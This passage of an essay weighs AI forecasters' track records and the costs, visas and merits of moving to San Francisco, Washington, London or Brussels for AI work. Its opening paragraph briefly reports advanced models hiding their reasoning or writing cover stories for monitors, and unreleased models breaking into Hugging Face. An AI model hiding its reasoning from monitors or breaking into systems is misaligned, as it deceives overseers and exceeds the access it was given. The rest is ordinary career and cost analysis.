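The technical forecasts did well, and most of the political ones failed or had yet to come true. The forecast about control may have been the least accurate. Aschenbrenner thought that reading a model's written reasoning was a badly underrated way to supervise it. By November 2026, Mills reports, researchers were saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Aschenbrenner was too optimistic even though he had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI and was as much of an insider on the subject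 as anyone.

AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), written after a group of friends spent a summer reading the essay, also found that the forecasts based on trend lines were holding up. The reviewer was less sure about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, because those available that autumn mostly failed at tasks on the internet. Less than a year later, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewer also asked whether Aschenbrenner deserves full credit if the gains came mostly from better ways of using models, since GPT-4.5, a larger model OpenAI released in early 2025, had disappointed people.

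*AI 2027*, a scenario that five authors from the AI safety world published in April 2025, has a more mixed record. It describes superintelligence arriving in 2027. Wang points out that the authors' median forecast was later than that from the start, and that they pushed it back further within six months. When they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. They did so before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which would probably improve the grade. According to Mills, even the laboratories' internal models had not surpassed people in virtually every field as of November 2026.

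The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with outsiders more directly in a 2022 tournament. It asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting many kinds of events, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave a 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups expected progress to be much slower than it was, but the experts were less wrong.

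By late 2026, the people who expected fast progress had been right about reasoning, mathematics and the rush to build data centres, but wrong about how governments would respond and too hopeful about control. Most of the dates they had forecast for AGI had not yet arrived.

None of these records isolates the effect of living in San Francisco. The tournament grouped people by expertise, and Aschenbrenner not only lived in the city but also had ability and a job at OpenAI. Dubach grants that people in the city know more about what happens inside the laboratories, but thinks that a reader of chip-industry analysis and investor presentations could have worked out most of Aschenbrenner's successful forecasts. A proper test would score people's forecasts before and after they moved, and compare them with the forecasts of similar people who didn't move.

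### Two people who don't fit

The cases of Schmidt and Branwen suggest that being close to AI isn't enough to judge it well. Schmidt was sceptical about AI while he was running Google, and in 2017, as executive chairman of its parent company, he said he had been "proven completely wrong" (Hackett 2017, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*). Branwen lived far from any hub but noticed results that people in the field neglected. He thinks a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu, which showed that performance kept improving predictably with scale, should have been the most important of its year. He told Patel that researchers were too busy discussing other things. It also helped that he had read journals from an earlier AI boom, so he knew what a bubble looked like and could see that this was different.

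Branwen's success does not show that living far from San Francisco improves judgement. Thousands of people in small towns were reading about AI, and people remember Branwen because he was right. He was also not fully independent of the laboratories. When asked in 2024 how he planned for the next few years, he said "the Anthropic timeline of 2028" was a good starting point. Opinions can spread from San Francisco to people who have never lived there, so a newcomer will not always get an independent view by asking someone in another city.

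Patel, by contrast, doubted that AGI was near, though he lives in San Francisco and has close friends at Anthropic. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that models could not learn on the job as a new employee does, and he gave even odds that they would do so by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term". He noted that laboratories were paying other companies to build exercises that taught models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models were about to teach themselves.

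He was a fairly mild dissenter, since 2032 is only a few years later than the dates his neighbours give. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 came sooner than his short-term caution would have suggested, but they don't settle his argument about learning on the job. Still, living in the city did not make him agree with his neighbours. His June essay also drew on experience that anyone with a subscription could have gained, as he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast.

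## What the move costs, and the case for Washington, London or Brussels

Anyone can spend a hundred hours with a language model for the price of a subscription, but it is harder to make friends at Anthropic from a distance. A newcomer who moves to San Francisco to do so will pay close to the highest rents in the city's history. The median one-bedroom rent there was $4,410 a month, up 26% in a year, according to *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市* (YuLi Wang, 2026), a December article in the newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Only New York was more expensive, at $4,610. The figures come from the rental website Zumper's November report, which covers more than a million homes for rent in the 100 largest American cities.

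San Francisco's one-bedroom rent first passed $4,000 in the spring, according to an earlier edition of Zumper's *National Rent Report*. In July, Song (2026) reported in *San Francisco rent prices hit new records* that it was still above $4,000 and rising faster than anywhere else in the country. Nationally, rents rose only 0.5% in the year to November, according to Apartment List's *National Rent Report*.

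Zumper tracks asking rents for vacant apartments, which are what a newcomer pays. Tenants who arrived years ago, especially those in older buildings with rent control, can pay much less, so people who give the advice may not know what it now costs to follow. Splitting a median two-bedroom apartment costs each person $3,310 a month, $1,100 less than living alone.

Part of the cost of moving to San Francisco for AI falls on residents who have nothing to do with AI. On 10 September 2026 Mayor Daniel Lurie called the rise in rents an "emergency" and announced measures to help tenants stay in their homes. Gilman (2026) notes in *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom* that more than two-thirds of San Franciscans rent. A tenants' advocate called the city's efforts so far "incomplete".

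Zumper's median rent for Washington is $2,250, about half of San Francisco's, according to ARLnow's *Arlington remains the D.C. area's most expensive rental market*. Apartment List's November figure for the wider Washington area was $1,954, according to McCaffrey's *Arlington apartments remain No. 5 priciest in the nation* (2026). UrbanTurf's *What Is Happening With DC-Area Rents In 2026?* (2026) reports that rents in the region fell 4.2% in the year to spring.

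The European figures are older, and they are averages, not medians. Trust for London's *Monthly rent by sector* (2026) gives £1,620 for a privately rented one-bedroom home in London in 2024/25. Private rents there rose only 2.2% in the year to June 2026, according to ONS, Britain's statistics office. Rent is higher in the centre, where Euronews (2025) gives £2,297 for a one-bedroom apartment. The Brussels average was €1,082 in the first half of 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Average rent now at least €1,000 across all of Brussels*.

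| City | One-bedroom rent per month | In dollars, at $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $4,410 | $4,410 |
| Washington | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| London, whole city | £1,620 | about $2,100 |
| London, centre | £2,297 | about $3,000 |
| Brussels | €1,082 | about $1,240 |

The order is the same when each comparison uses a single dataset. Euronews found higher one-bedroom rents in San Francisco than in London in one dataset, and The Brussels Times' *How does Brussels compare on cost-of-living to nearby capitals?* found Brussels cheaper than London in another.

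Branwen would move for a stipend of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, at least four times the $12,000 salary mentioned in the title of Branwen's interview. The median rent for a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco is now $52,920 a year, so the lower figure would not cover it.

### Who can get a visa

Most foreigners cannot move first and look for work later, because an American work visa generally starts with an employer's petition. Most employers share an annual limit of 85,000 new H-1Bs, the main visa for graduates, and the government holds a lottery when they request more. In December 2025 it adopted a rule that gives higher-paid jobs better odds in the lottery, which favours an engineer with an offer from a large laboratory over a junior employee of a start-up.

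In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 charge to new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the country. Official guidance the next month exempted people already in the United States who were changing from another status, such as a student visa. A federal judge in Washington upheld the charge that December. Trump's order was due to lapse after twelve months unless he extended it, so applicants need to check whether it is still in force. A company that pays engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year could afford the charge, but a small safety group in Berkeley might have to hire someone else.

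The O-1 visa has no lottery. It is for people with "extraordinary ability", which they can show through prizes, publications, high pay or similar evidence, but an employer or agent must still apply for them. Studying in America takes longer but is easier for a beginner, since student visas have long allowed science and engineering graduates to work for up to three years after a degree. Visitors may attend conferences and job interviews but may not take a job. Immigration trouble can continue after arrival, as it did for the guest at Liu's dinner party who had not left the Bay Area in four years.

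### The argument over expensive cities

Effective altruists have argued online about whether living in a hub is worth the money. One who argues against it lives in Sheffield, in the north of England, and resisted several people's urging to move to the Bay Area. The writer bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield for £70,000 and estimates that housing in London would cost three to six times as much. Someone with low expenses can take a risk on a new organisation, spend longer looking for the right job, or stop work for a while to study. The writer thinks most people overestimate the benefits of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. The writer's friends in such cities mostly work from home, go to at most two events a month, and often barely talk to anyone when they visit a shared office.

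This advice is for people who can do most of their work from anywhere, a condition as easy to overlook as Patel's "if you're trying to do AI". The writer makes exceptions for people early in their careers, who benefit from every introduction, and for people whose colleagues already share an office. Many of the people told to move to San Francisco are early in their careers.

The main reply is that a person who spends $40,000 a year can save at most $40,000 by being frugal, but the right job or collaborator might multiply their earnings or impact by ten. On this view, people should move to the boomtown of their own field, which means San Francisco for AI, Berkeley or London for AI safety, and Washington for policy. Another reply came from someone who moved home to Melbourne after living in Oxford and London. They suspect their impact fell sharply, even though they still travel to one or two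 conferences a year, because they found networking, close connections and casual conversations much better in a hub.

A third participant's experience supports both sides. He moved to Paraguay, saved 80 to 90% of his earnings, and used the savings to start a project that donors would not have understood at first. He later raised outside funding for it. He admits he might have achieved more in the United States if living there had helped him raise more money.

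The ceiling on savings is real, but a tenfold gain counts only to the extent that moving makes it more likely. Suppose, as an illustration, that moving costs an extra $30,000 and that a particular job is worth $300,000 more to the mover than their next-best option. The move pays on average if

(increase in the chance of getting the job) × $300,000 > $30,000

so the chance has to rise by more than 10 percentage points. Someone with a 5% chance from home would need better than 15% in San Francisco. A very strong candidate who already has a 95% chance cannot gain 10 points at all, and should wait for the offer.

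The $30,000 is realistic for one year, since rent alone is about $26,000 higher in San Francisco than in Washington. If the search takes two years, the cost doubles and the required increase doubles to 20 points. The $300,000 is easier to get wrong, because it represents the extra pay from the job, not the salary. An engineer who would earn $200,000 elsewhere and $300,000 at a laboratory gains $100,000 a year before tax, and would have to stay three years for the job to be worth $300,000.

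Frugal people need a smaller benefit to justify the move. One effective altruist spending a few months in San Francisco reported that living there cost only about $1,100 a month more than in a cheaper part of Europe, and over half of the difference went on a desk in a shared office. They kept other costs down by living in a very cheap shared flat and eating beans, protein powder and the office's leftovers, which few people with children could do. At an extra $1,100 a month, a year costs $13,200 more, so the move needs to add only 4.4 points.

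Nobody knows how many percentage points a move adds to the chance of being hired. The corrected version of Moretti's patent study found no gain in output from moving, and it did not measure hiring. The calculation also ignores how the effect of a loss depends on a person's savings. Losing $30,000 would force someone with only that much saved to go home, while someone with $200,000 could keep looking for a job.

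### Visiting instead

A two-month stay, which Douglas offered to pay for, would cost about $8,800 in median rent, or perhaps $10,000 with flights. In the same illustration, it is worth the money if it adds more than 3.3 points. Staying the whole year costs another $20,000, so it is the better choice only if the other ten months add at least 6.7 more points. They often won't if the Sheffield writer is right that most of the benefit comes in the first three months.

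Branwen's career supports the case for visiting, since he first met Patel at a private conference, and the interview and donations followed. But he was already well known to AI researchers, and an unknown visitor would find it harder to get two hours with anyone.

Visits can also make living there look better than it is. An organiser of Rationalist gatherings on the East Coast describes a man, a composite of several real people, who goes to a conference at Lighthaven and talks late into the night with strangers who soon feel like old friends. He moves to Berkeley and finds that half of them live in Austin, Seattle or New York. Those who do live nearby are busy, and his dinners are no longer catered. The organiser suggests finding out where the people one talked to live before deciding to move, and did this after an event in New York before moving to Boston. The organiser runs a rival event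 and so has a reason to tell this story, but the advice is easy to follow.

### Washington and the East Coast

In 2022 an effective altruist argued that the movement's American centre should be the East Coast from Boston to Washington, and that new organisations should stop choosing the Bay Area by default. The region has more leading universities, biosecurity researchers in Boston and Baltimore, and the federal government in Washington. A flight to London takes eight hours from New York and eleven from San Francisco, and the East Coast's working day overlaps more with Europe's. The writer also thought that distance from Silicon Valley would improve the movement's reputation.

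Critics answered that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart to count as one hub, because people in different cities cannot meet every week. One critic dismissed the saving in living costs as tiny. That objection was fair in 2022 but is much weaker now that rent in San Francisco is nearly twice Washington's. It still holds for New York, which costs more than either city.

The writer and the critics disagreed less about AI than it seemed. The writer accepted that AI work should stay centred in the Bay Area, and the critics who cared most about AI wanted people there to influence the laboratories and recruit their researchers. People who work on AI policy are in a different position, because they need to understand the technology but their decisions are made in a capital. An official who has never spoken to anyone at a laboratory may write a rule that engineers can easily get around.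 Governments have responded by sending a few people to San Francisco. The European Union opened an office there in 2022, and Britain announced one for its AI institute in 2024. Most policy staff can stay in the capital and learn what they need through regular trips and a few good technical contacts.

Someone who wants to write federal law needs to be in Washington, because Congress and its staff are there. The federal centre for testing AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, needs people who can run technical evaluations and people who can write policy. The Horizon fellowships place newcomers with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks for up to two years.

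Nationality restricts these jobs more than jobs at the laboratories. Federal agencies hire almost only American citizens, and Congress can pay citizens and some permanent residents seeking citizenship. Think tanks can hire anyone with permission to work. An Indian engineer might therefore find it easier to join OpenAI than the government office that tests OpenAI's models.

### London

London suits people who want access to both research and policy. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so a researcher can work at a frontier lab without moving to California. One reply to the East Coast proposal cited DeepMind to argue that AI research is less concentrated than Californians think. It added that Stanford was the only Bay Area university in the top 20 of a ranking of AI research.

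The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, employs researchers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its scientists have direct contact with both ministers and AI laboratories, which is rare in Washington and rarer in San Francisco. Independent researchers can also work alongside others at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that serves some of the same functions as Constellation in Berkeley.

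The institute follows civil service rules, which admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many Europeans who settled there before Brexit. Departments can make exceptions when they cannot find a suitable candidate, so Americans may be eligible for some posts and can check each vacancy notice. Security clearance can also be harder to get without several years' residence in Britain. DeepMind is a private employer and can sponsor foreign staff. Britain also offers recent graduates of leading foreign universities a two-year visa that requires no job offer, which makes it legally easier for many newcomers to look for work in London than in San Francisco.

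They do not have to pay London rents to do so. Trains from Sheffield take about two hours, and the writer who lives there still goes to events in London.

### Brussels

The case for Brussels depends on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, including those in San Francisco. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its rules. Lawyers and policy specialists in Brussels can therefore affect what the companies do, and the office also needs engineers who can judge whether a company's safety tests are any good.

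Staff jobs there normally require citizenship of an EU country. Recent graduates usually enter through the Commission's Blue Book traineeship, which pays a grant for five months and accepts a few people from outside the EU. The Talos Fellowship trains people for careers in European AI policy and places some of them with think tanks. Neither guarantees a permanent post, but trying this route is cheap. Five months in an average one-bedroom apartment in Brussels costs about $6,200, roughly $2,600 less than two months in San Francisco.
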